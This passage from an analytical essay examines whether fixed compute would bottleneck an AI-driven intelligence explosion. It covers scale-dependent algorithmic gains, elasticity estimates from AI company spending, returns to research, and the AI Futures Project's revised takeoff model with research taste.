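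|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention nearly doubles the cost of training the smaller model but adds very little to the cost of training the larger one, as the team expected. A laboratory that tested it only on the smaller model would have overestimated its cost at the larger scale.

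The experiments only weakly support the theory, though. The two models differ in size by only a factor of two, and the team didn't test mixture of experts, which has one of the largest estimated gains. The supposedly compute-independent changes also lost about half their combined gain as the model grew. Oddly, the published results show sparse attention ending with a better score than the unmodified model at the larger size, which by the team's definition should have given a gain above 1.

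Josephson answers Davidson's point about extrapolation by saying that leading companies' "small" experiments are no longer small and may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That is enough to reveal many compute-dependent advances without constant runs at the frontier. This objection is also a concession, because if mid-sized experiments are enough, a company with OpenBrain's ten million H100-equivalents could run a great many of them.

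### Where the measured gains came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for scale-dependence. Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

They first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time. Most components saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times because the gains overlapped. Kokotajlo and Lifland's breakdowns for the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher multiply separate gains in the same way. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the team could explain less than a 100-fold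 gain at small scale.

So they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, at a range of sizes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, quotes figures from an early version of the results. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. If the same trend held at smaller scales, the advantage would vanish at around 10^13 operations, and a researcher working at that scale would have seen no reason to switch to transformers.

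Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trend up to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 operations. In the revised version of their paper, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain at that scale, a better balance between model size and training data for a further 3.7-fold gain, and all other innovations for 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about a fifth of algorithmic gains to the transformer, though they warned that this share might be too low if the transformer also made larger runs more productive.

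Research on how to divide compute between model size and training data shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 a team led by Kaplan concluded from its experiments that, as compute grows, developers should enlarge their models much faster than their datasets. Developers followed this advice and trained their models on too little data. In 2022 another team found that models and datasets should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced much of the discrepancy to choices in the 2020 study that had distorted its results for the smallest models.

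Ho finds the case for scale-dependence persuasive but not conclusive. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results come from runs of fewer than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Their analysis also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

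### What this means for a company with fixed compute

Davidson (2026), a November reply to this research titled *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Mixture of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

A company that can no longer enlarge its training runs loses the automatic progress it used to get as existing ideas became more useful at larger scales. The benefit of this one idea grew nearly fourfold as the company's runs grew from 10^20 to 10^25 operations. In AI 2027, no run may be larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder, so the benefit of ideas already in use stops growing and all further algorithmic progress has to come from new ones.

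Past rates of progress may therefore be a poor guide to what research alone can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which developers add mixture of experts to transformers once and then just train larger models every year. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

Ho applies this to *r*, the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion. Existing estimates of *r* assume that efficiency improves about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a rate of about six times, and Ho's best guess is ten times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A higher rate raises *r*. But if much of the improvement came from larger training runs, the estimates of *r* are too high, because they count that improvement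 as a result of research effort. Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into this, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Davidson had given 10 to 40% for much the same event.

Davidson agrees that scale-dependent algorithms count against an explosion, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In his example, which uses invented numbers, if training compute grows about fourfold a year, the gain from mixture of experts rises by only 4% in three months, compared with nearly fourfold over the whole range. Estimates based on such frequent measurements would include little progress that was due to scale. He has asked companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

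Researchers still have to find new scale-dependent ideas. A single small experiment is unreliable for this, but a series of them at different sizes could reveal a good idea if the results aren't too noisy. In Davidson's example, a researcher who sees a 10% gain at 10^20 operations might well ignore it. But if the gain rises steadily, it is about 1.4 times at 10^21 operations and 1.8 times at 10^22, which is a thousandth of the full run. Someone who tested the idea at all three sizes could see the trend and guess that it would continue.

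Past innovations support the view that small experiments can stand in for large ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more compute to develop than training GPT-2 did, and a quarter took almost none. The transformer's inventors did all their experiments on one machine with eight chips.

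Among the innovations that did need significant compute, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. If notable models' training compute grew about fourfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the compute needed for a typical innovation fell about tenfold every five years as a share of a large run. This is some of the best evidence for Davidson's claim that researchers can learn from experiments using ever smaller fractions of frontier compute.

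However, the analysis has a serious gap, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, leaving out failed attempts and most of the later work that confirmed the innovation in large models. The figures therefore show that inventing something can take little compute, but not how much compute companies used to find out which of many such inventions were worth using.

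### How well small runs predict large ones

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers the most optimistic recent evidence. It argues that small experiments have a bad reputation because researchers don't tune them properly. Small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When the team tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no regular relationship between size and performance. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately.

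This method suits a company with plenty of AI labour, because a superhuman coder could do the thorough tuning that human researchers rarely have the patience for. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip, and a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 of these small runs.

As a test, the team returned to the question of where in a transformer to put the normalization layers, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Using models of up to 134 million parameters, and only as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, they favored the design that is now standard. Choosing it took some judgement, because one way of fitting the curves predicted that the other design would do better at sizes beyond those they tested. They preferred the standard design partly because it was easier to tune, and they already knew that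 the field had chosen it.

They also found that curves fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave good predictions up to 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest fitted model. When they extrapolated much further, the predictions varied widely depending on which small runs they sampled. Training compute in their experiments grows with the square of model size, so a model eight times larger takes 64 times the compute. The largest runs used to fit the curves therefore took about 1.6% of the compute of the largest run they predicted well, which is close to Davidson's example of a near-frontier experiment.

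Other researchers have extrapolated further. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how one fixed recipe will scale is easier than choosing between recipes, and the paper lists many cases where predictions failed once developers changed the training data or other parts of the recipe. It also points out that small runs alone can't show whether their results will carry over, so someone has to check at larger scale.

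The gains from an innovation can also shrink as models grow. Several new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training, look much better than the standard choice in small models. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a study in which the gains from one family of them fell as models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and the ranking of optimizers changed with the length of training. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." AI researchers who produced thousands of promising small results would need some way to weed out those that don't hold up at scale, and the obvious way is to run near-frontier experiments.

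### Progress from better data

Much of the progress may have come from better training data instead of better algorithms, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues. Ho thinks data quality explains recent gains better than scale-dependence does, because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by combining model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10^19 operations, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han add that the newer designs probably mattered mainly because they made much larger runs possible, a benefit their small runs couldn't measure.

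Greenblatt said that many improvements to training data seem like things automated researchers could test by training models on different data and comparing the results. If so, better data could bring fast progress with few large experiments. But small runs are a less reliable guide to data than to model design. Researchers usually compare designs by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which Kaplan calls an "excellent research tool". Lourie and colleagues warn that the relationship between loss and ability changes when the data changes, and they exclude research on data from their claims. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm.

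*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to measure how well small models predict which datasets are best for large ones. When the small models used standard learning rates, the correlation between their ranking of datasets and the large models' ranking was below 0.75. Much lower learning rates made the small models considerably more reliable. This simple change of method reduced the need for larger experiments, which is the kind of improvement Davidson expects abundant AI researchers to find.

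For some ideas, the capability of the model used to test them matters more than the size of the training run. Ho suggests that training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, whereas the same training matters a great deal for models like GPT-4. Davidson's way of counting experiments is right for this kind of research. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, an experiment that requires a model as good as GPT-4 will need a tenth as much compute each year, and a company with fixed compute can run ten times as many. Efficiency gains don't increase the number of experiments the company can run on ideas that work only in models as good as its best.

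## What data from AI companies say about replacing compute with labour

The estimates of substitutability discussed so far come from factories, polls and thought experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu instead studied how much compute and staff OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024 as the prices of both changed. They found that labour replaces compute easily if research doesn't need near-frontier experiments, but hardly at all if it does.

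### How purchases reveal substitutability

Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that minimises the cost of its research responds by using more compute per researcher, and how much more it uses gives σ, the elasticity of substitution. If the price of compute halves and σ is 1, the company uses twice as much compute per researcher and splits its budget as before. If σ is above 1, it uses more than twice as much and compute's share of its spending rises, while if σ is below 1, it uses less than twice as much and that share falls.

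Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the equation

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the average wage and *p* is the price of compute. The constant differs between companies, to allow for lasting differences in productivity. With 27 observations, one for each company in each year, they found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When compute became 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee.

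They then tried a version in which the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments. They measured this as research compute divided by training compute, so a company that doubles both can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimated σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The CES formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

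The answer reverses because training runs grew so fast. In the following invented example, the price of compute halves relative to wages while training runs become eight times larger.

| | Compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Halves | Rises 4-fold |
| Amount per researcher | Rises 4-fold | Halves |
| Spending relative to wages | Doubles | Doubles |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

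The company spends the same amount on the same chips in both columns. When compute takes up a growing share of its budget even though compute has become cheaper, the company must be replacing labour with it. If compute has instead become more expensive, the company must be unable to do without it.

In AI 2027, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) brings a 900-fold increase in labour, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect to make progress about 21 times faster before they adjust for ability and diversity. With α at 0.5 and no parallelization penalty, the CES formula gives a speedup of about 300 times if σ is 2.58 and no speedup if σ is zero.

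### Weaknesses in the data

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. The table gives σ for each, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have been helping | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
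| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The paper describes all the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which makes compute and labour complements. With α at 0.5, that estimate would cap the speedup at about 325, which allows the forecast's 250 but not its 2,000. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1, the value at which there is no cap.

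The paper doesn't explain the new price calculation. When discussing an earlier draft, the authors suggested treating better algorithms as a fall in the price of compute, since better algorithms let the same chips do more. But they also increase the effective amount of compute a company uses. Counting both effects should bring an estimate of 2.58 closer to 1 without taking it below 1. If the authors counted only the effect on price, 0.89 is too low.

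The near-frontier result has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. They warn that their near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

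The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, because Whitfill and Wu calculate research compute from it and then control for it. The close fit of this version, which accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, is therefore unsurprising. Adding this control can also change the compute version's estimate of σ even if that version is right, contrary to what Whitfill and Wu argue, because training compute determines the quantity being explained.

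The assumed ratio may also be far off. Denain and Wu estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If the ratio of research to training compute had always been nine to one, the estimates of σ would be the same, because the error would affect only the constant. But they would be wrong if the ratio changed as compute became cheaper.

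The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Average wages came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but most of the rest came from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The authors used cloud rental rates for compute prices and guessed which chips each company used. When they allowed for their uncertainty about the data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 for the compute version and 0.42 for the near-frontier version.

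The method also assumes that companies balance their spending correctly. One reader of the draft guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from doubling its researchers but only 1.18 times from doubling its chips. If that is right and output follows the Cobb-Douglas function, Anthropic should spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent less on salaries in 2024 ($700 million) than on research compute ($1 billion). Companies may be unable to hire and absorb good researchers fast enough, in which case their spending is weaker evidence of how well one input replaces the other.

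Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as the same, so their σ, like the factory estimates, describes only the effect of hiring more people. It can't show whether better researchers would get more out of each experiment, which the forecast's rise from 25 to 250 requires.

Together, the results give little reason to favour either version. Whitfill and Wu themselves call their findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper with Cunningham and other colleagues.

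### How long a speedup lasts

The elasticity σ affects how much a sudden increase in labour speeds up research. Whether the speedup then grows or fades depends on whether *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. This *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, so if *r* is 2, doubling that input makes software four times as efficient.

Davidson and Houlden enter the initial speedup and *r* separately in their model. Each doubling of software takes

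2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here *p* measures how much extra parallel labour raises the pace, and their middle estimate is 0.3. Suppose automation initially makes progress 8 times faster, their median. After software has improved 1,000-fold, the pace is about 38 times today's if *r* stays at 4, 11 times if it stays at 1.2 and only twice if it stays at 0.6. The initial speedup is 8 in every case. (In their full model *r* falls as software approaches its limits, so these examples exaggerate how long an acceleration would last.)

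In AI 2027, *r* affects the human-only years, not the multipliers. The total stock of research grows from 10 years to 15, or just under 0.6 doublings, between an AI that matches the company's median researcher and one that matches its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this improvement would make progress about 5 times faster, or 2.3 doublings, so *r* is about 4. They also tried ten extra years instead of five, which gives an *r* of about 2.3.

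The next table shows how different values of *r* would affect the step from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). It uses the forecast's method, with the multiplier rising from 25 to 250 in every row. The last row extends their calculation to Davidson and Houlden's value, and is only rough because the two pairs of authors measure software in different units.

| *r* | Human-only years from SAR to SIAR | Calendar time at the forecast's speedups |
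|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 3.5 months |
| 2.3 | 60 | 11 months |
| 1.2 | 520 | 8 years |

A critic could therefore accept all the forecast's multipliers and still expect a much slower takeoff.

### Why estimates of *r* differ

Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it in stages.

| What the estimate includes | *r* |
|---|---|
| Improvement in training efficiency for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
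| More capable models as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding | 4 |
| No growth in the number of experiments that compute allows | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of the hardware | 1.7 |
| Fewer easy discoveries left by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their range for the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6. Several of the adjustments are guesses. For example, they doubled the estimate to account for capability because small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

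Kokotajlo and Lifland think a doubling is far too little because of the weight they give to new abilities. They would measure progress "up", by asking how much more compute the old methods would need to match today's systems. The answer could be very large or even infinite. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs.

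This is a reasonable argument that efficiency figures understate progress, but it doesn't show by how much, and the figure of 4 is based on a guess and a poll of eight people. Measuring up may also partly capture the value of larger training runs, if the new methods outperform older ones only at large scale.

New abilities may not be enough to sustain an acceleration either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many tasks and separates the share of tasks that AI can do from how much work it can do on them with a given amount of compute. If AI can do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and if it only gets more efficient, the company has to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks. In the long run, the slower kind of improvement determines whether progress accelerates.

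Tadepalli measured capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and found returns of 3.45, not far below Kokotajlo and Lifland's 4. But he estimated the returns for efficiency at only 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He got this estimate by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). Both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on noisy historical data.

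His result doesn't directly refute Kokotajlo and Lifland. He counts doing the same task better as an efficiency gain, which would include much of the improvement in research taste that they expect. His estimates of efficiency growth may miss such gains, because they mostly measure how few resources models need to reach a fixed score.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method to estimate *r* at about 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which includes both staff and compute, each triple every year. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett think *r* is probably near or below 1 once experiments and data are taken into account. The disagreement over whether AI progress would accelerate is therefore largely about how much to reduce *r* to account for fixed compute.

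### Counting compute cuts the returns by two thirds

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made this deduction explicit in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They measured research inputs from OpenAI's growth after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and output from estimates for language models in general.

| Quantity | Growth rate (natural logarithm) | Approximate yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
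| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| Training efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3-fold |

To combine compute and staff into one measure of research effort, they needed to know how much each contributes. If companies spend their money efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much a 1% increase in it adds to research. OpenAI's 2024 budget for salaries and research compute gives compute a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, including their shares in the company, and taking a broader view of research spending raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 67%, so the returns are

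*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

Whitfill and colleagues use the same 0.95 in their forecast of AI time horizons. Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by the number of published papers and got higher values, which Tadepalli lists as 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

None of these figures accounts for compute being fixed. When only labour grows, *r* has to be multiplied by labour's share, about a third here, so Ho and Whitfill divide all their estimates by three.

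| Measure of research input | *r* when both inputs grow | *r* when only labour grows |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Staff and compute at OpenAI | 0.95 | 0.32 |

All three results are well below 1, so an initial speedup would fade. Ho's later guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year would raise the 0.95 to 2, but dividing by three would still give only 0.67. With the same growth in inputs, efficiency would have to improve more than thirtyfold a year for the final figure to exceed 1. But dividing Kokotajlo and Lifland's 4 by three would give about 1.3, so progress would still accelerate.

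Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller deduction for the lack of growth in experiments, lowering their estimate from 4 to 3. They argued that companies had not been able to run more near-frontier experiments over time anyway, so past progress can't have come from running more of them. They also expected improvements made after the main training run to depend less on experiments. If they had instead divided 4 by three and kept their later adjustments in proportion, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

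Dividing by three is right only if σ is 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* models the other cases. If σ is above 1, as in the paper's compute version, abundant labour eventually makes up for fixed compute and there is no lasting deduction. If σ is below 1, as in its near-frontier version, the contribution of extra labour shrinks towards zero. Progress could then keep accelerating only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that a fixed human workforce could also cause an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

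The deduction also assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. Davidson argues that it does, in which case both inputs grow together and there is nothing to deduct. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, *r* would then be between 0.95 and 1.89, close enough to 1 for the outcome to be uncertain. When readers of Whitfill and Wu's draft raised this point, the two agreed that an explosion could then happen even with σ below 1, unless researchers need experiments at a frontier that keeps moving. So *r* and σ both depend on how well small experiments can substitute for large ones.

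Ho and Whitfill caution that their inputs are imperfect. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute misses academic research, whose resources have probably grown more slowly, so including academia would raise *r*. They also assume that software has improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up that improvement.

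Whitfill and colleagues make the most extreme assumption, partly for simplicity, that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Adding human labour changed their forecast only slightly. With labour included, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth in the length of tasks AI can do by about 45%, instead of 50%. This result provides little evidence about automated research, because they added a human workforce growing 1.6-fold a year, not one that suddenly grows 900-fold.

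### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill concluded that further analysis of existing data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. Random assignment would remove a major weakness of the company data, in which compute, staff and training runs all grew together. They also wanted researchers to test how well algorithms developed in small runs work in large ones, and how much progress comes from better data.

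Researchers have since made progress on the last two questions. Lourie and colleagues tested how well small training runs predict the results of larger ones, and Patel and Han separated the effects of newer datasets from those of newer model designs. But both studies used models that are small by leading companies' standards. As Ho and Whitfill acknowledged, testing whether an innovation works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

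Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomized trials to measure σ. In September 2026, the data that Cunningham and colleagues most wanted AI companies to produce still included results from a trial that gives teams random amounts of labour and compute. They called this trial expensive and suggested a cheaper alternative that uses AI agents in place of human researchers.

Such a trial could test conditions that data on companies' past spending cannot cover. An experimenter could give a hundred agents the chips that normally serve one, or run the same agents on more or less capable models. The first test would show how well more researchers make up for scarce compute, and the second would show how well better researchers do. The main difficulty would be scale, because agents improving a small model might never encounter the problems that require near-frontier experiments.

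## Research taste as a multiplier on compute in the authors' revised model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the calculations behind AI 2027 with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. *Takeoff Forecast* had assigned a multiplier to each milestone. The new model calculates the pace of research at every moment from the company's coding labour, experiment compute and research taste, and it allows the supply of compute to grow. It also uses the critics' CES function. The authors now accept that compute caps what extra coding labour can achieve, but they place research taste outside the function, so the cap doesn't apply to it.

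### The new formula

A researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, talked to the authors for an hour and then wrote out their equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement. Coding labour and experiment compute combine into "experiment throughput", roughly the amount of experimentation the company gets done:

*X* = [α(*K*^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(*L*^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

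Here *K* is experiment compute and *L* is coding labour, both expressed below as multiples of today's level. The median ρ is about −0.155, within the range of −0.2 to 0 that Davidson had settled on. The exponents allow for diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.5, having a hundred times as many coders has the same effect as making the original coders ten times faster. With an exponent of 0.65, a hundredfold increase in compute counts as about a twentyfold increase.

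Coding labour is itself a combination of many tasks that can hardly replace one another, with a ρ of −2. If AIs are bad at one of them, it holds back the rest, much as Newman argued. Research taste, *T*, then multiplies the result:

research effort = *T* × *X*

Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would make research about 15 times faster in this model. That implies an α of about 0.66, which makes compute the scarcer input today. With the same α, a company that lost 90% of its experiment compute would do research at 36% of its current pace, close to the 40% that the authors assumed for AI 2027. But the authors are very unsure how large the speedup from unlimited coding labour would be. According to the METR researcher's summary, their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201, which includes nearly every position in the dispute over compute.

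The next table uses these values to compare different improvements. It is an illustrative calculation and doesn't come from the authors.

| Change, with everything else as today | Pace of research |
|---|---|
| Twice as many coders | 1.12 times |
| Twice the experiment compute | 1.34 times |
| Twice the research taste | 2 times |
| 30 times as many coders, each 30 times faster | 3.8 times |
| A million times as many coders | 5.2 times |
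| Unlimited coders | 15 times |

To match a doubling of taste, the company would need about 95 times as many coders or about five times the experiment compute. The fourth row corresponds to the superhuman coder (SC). The revised formula gives it a multiplier of a little less than 4, between AI 2027's figure of 5 and Greenblatt's guess of 3.

The authors make a large concession to the critics when they write that further progress in automating coding will "matter less and less" as the company runs short of experiment compute. Lifland expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from research taste. He told AXRP that taste will eventually become a bottleneck too, but only because there is a limit to how good it can get.

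### Does taste multiply everything?

Lifland describes better taste as "a multiplier on your experiment compute", and also says that five times better taste gives five times the research effort. These are different claims, and his model matches the second, because taste multiplies the final result. Five times the compute produces only about twice the research effort in the model, because extra compute has diminishing returns and the coders can't keep up with it.

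The difference becomes very large at the later milestones. The revised model assumes that the best researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. A company's average is slightly above its median, so a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has about 3.4 times the taste of an average colleague. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) has about 46 times the average. The illustrative figures below assume that each AI has the same speed and number of copies as in AI 2027, and that compute stays fixed.

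| Milestone | Multiplier in AI 2027 | Revised formula | Revised formula if taste multiplied only experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| SAR | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| SIAR | 250 | 180 | 26 |

A critic could accept every number in the revised model and still reject most of the speedup just by moving *T* inside the brackets.

The authors have a good reason for keeping taste outside. Their estimate measures how much more the best researchers learn from each experiment they select. If each experiment is worth twice as much, a company learns twice as much from the same number of experiments, without additional coders. But good judgement is also partly about avoiding experiments that are redundant or bound to fail. Avoiding those frees up chips, so the company gains only what it would from having extra chips. The right answer for human researchers is therefore probably somewhere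 between the last two columns, and nearer the authors' version if their respondents understood the question as intended. Nobody has any evidence about the right answer for an AI with 46 times the average researcher's taste.

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular parameter values. The two columns support his view.

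### When better taste is enough

The authors call the fastest kind of takeoff a taste-only singularity. After AI has taken over all of the research, each doubling of the speedup takes less time than the last, even with no more compute and no better coding. Lifland explained the loop behind it to AXRP in roughly these steps:

1. Better taste increases research effort.
2. Effort accumulates into a stock of research.
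3. A larger stock makes software more efficient. For each tenfold gain in efficiency, the stock has to grow by β orders of magnitude.
4. More efficient software produces AIs with better taste. Each tenfold gain in efficiency raises research effort by M orders of magnitude.

Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. In the December model the medians were about 0.248 for M and 0.315 for β. A tenfold gain in software efficiency therefore requires 10^0.315, or 2.1, times as much cumulative research, but makes the company's research only 10^0.248, or 1.8, times as fast. The work grows faster than the ability to do it. Each doubling of the speedup takes

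2^(β/M − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the one before, so with median values there is no taste-only singularity.

AI 2027's median parameters implied that each doubling would take only about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes three months, six doublings, nearly enough to raise a multiplier of 25 to 2,000, would take about nine months at that ratio and two and a half years at the revised model's ratio. The full model is faster than this because compute keeps growing and coding still helps a little. The uncertainty is wide, with successive doublings getting faster in 38% of the simulations and speeding up at least as sharply as in AI 2027 in 17%.

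M depends on two estimates. One is the ratio between the best and the median researcher, which comes mostly from surveys like the original poll. The other is the slope, which is how quickly AIs move through and beyond the human range as their general capabilities improve. Lifland's team estimated the slope from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range in other domains. The slope accounts for most of the difference from AI 2027. In an update to its forecasts, the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland raised both estimates in August 2026 after seeing early results from a test of AI research taste. Kokotajlo and a third author, Brendan Halstead, use higher slopes than Lifland.

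The table below shows what their values imply for M if β stays at 0.315 for everyone. The authors may not all use that value.

| Median estimates | Slope | Best researcher's taste relative to the median | M | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
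| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

On these assumptions the authors disagree about whether taste alone would be enough, and fairly small changes in either estimate can reverse the answer.

β is less a matter of opinion, but it depends on how fast software has been improving. The simulation starts more than a decade in the past, and the authors choose β so that it reproduces the progress since then. A rough version of this calculation can use Ho and Whitfill's figures for the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, discounted by the exponents in the new formula. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, β would be about 0.3. At sixfold a year it would be about 0.39, slightly above even Kokotajlo's M. At threefold, the rate behind most older estimates, it would be about 0.64, and none of the authors' values of M would come close. The case for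 a taste-only singularity therefore depends heavily on recent software progress having been very fast, and on research having caused it instead of larger training runs.

### The error in the old timelines model

The AI Futures Project needed β partly because its earlier forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive had no equivalent. In that forecast, the authors unknowingly assumed that a multiplier of 2 meant a lasting doubling of software progress.

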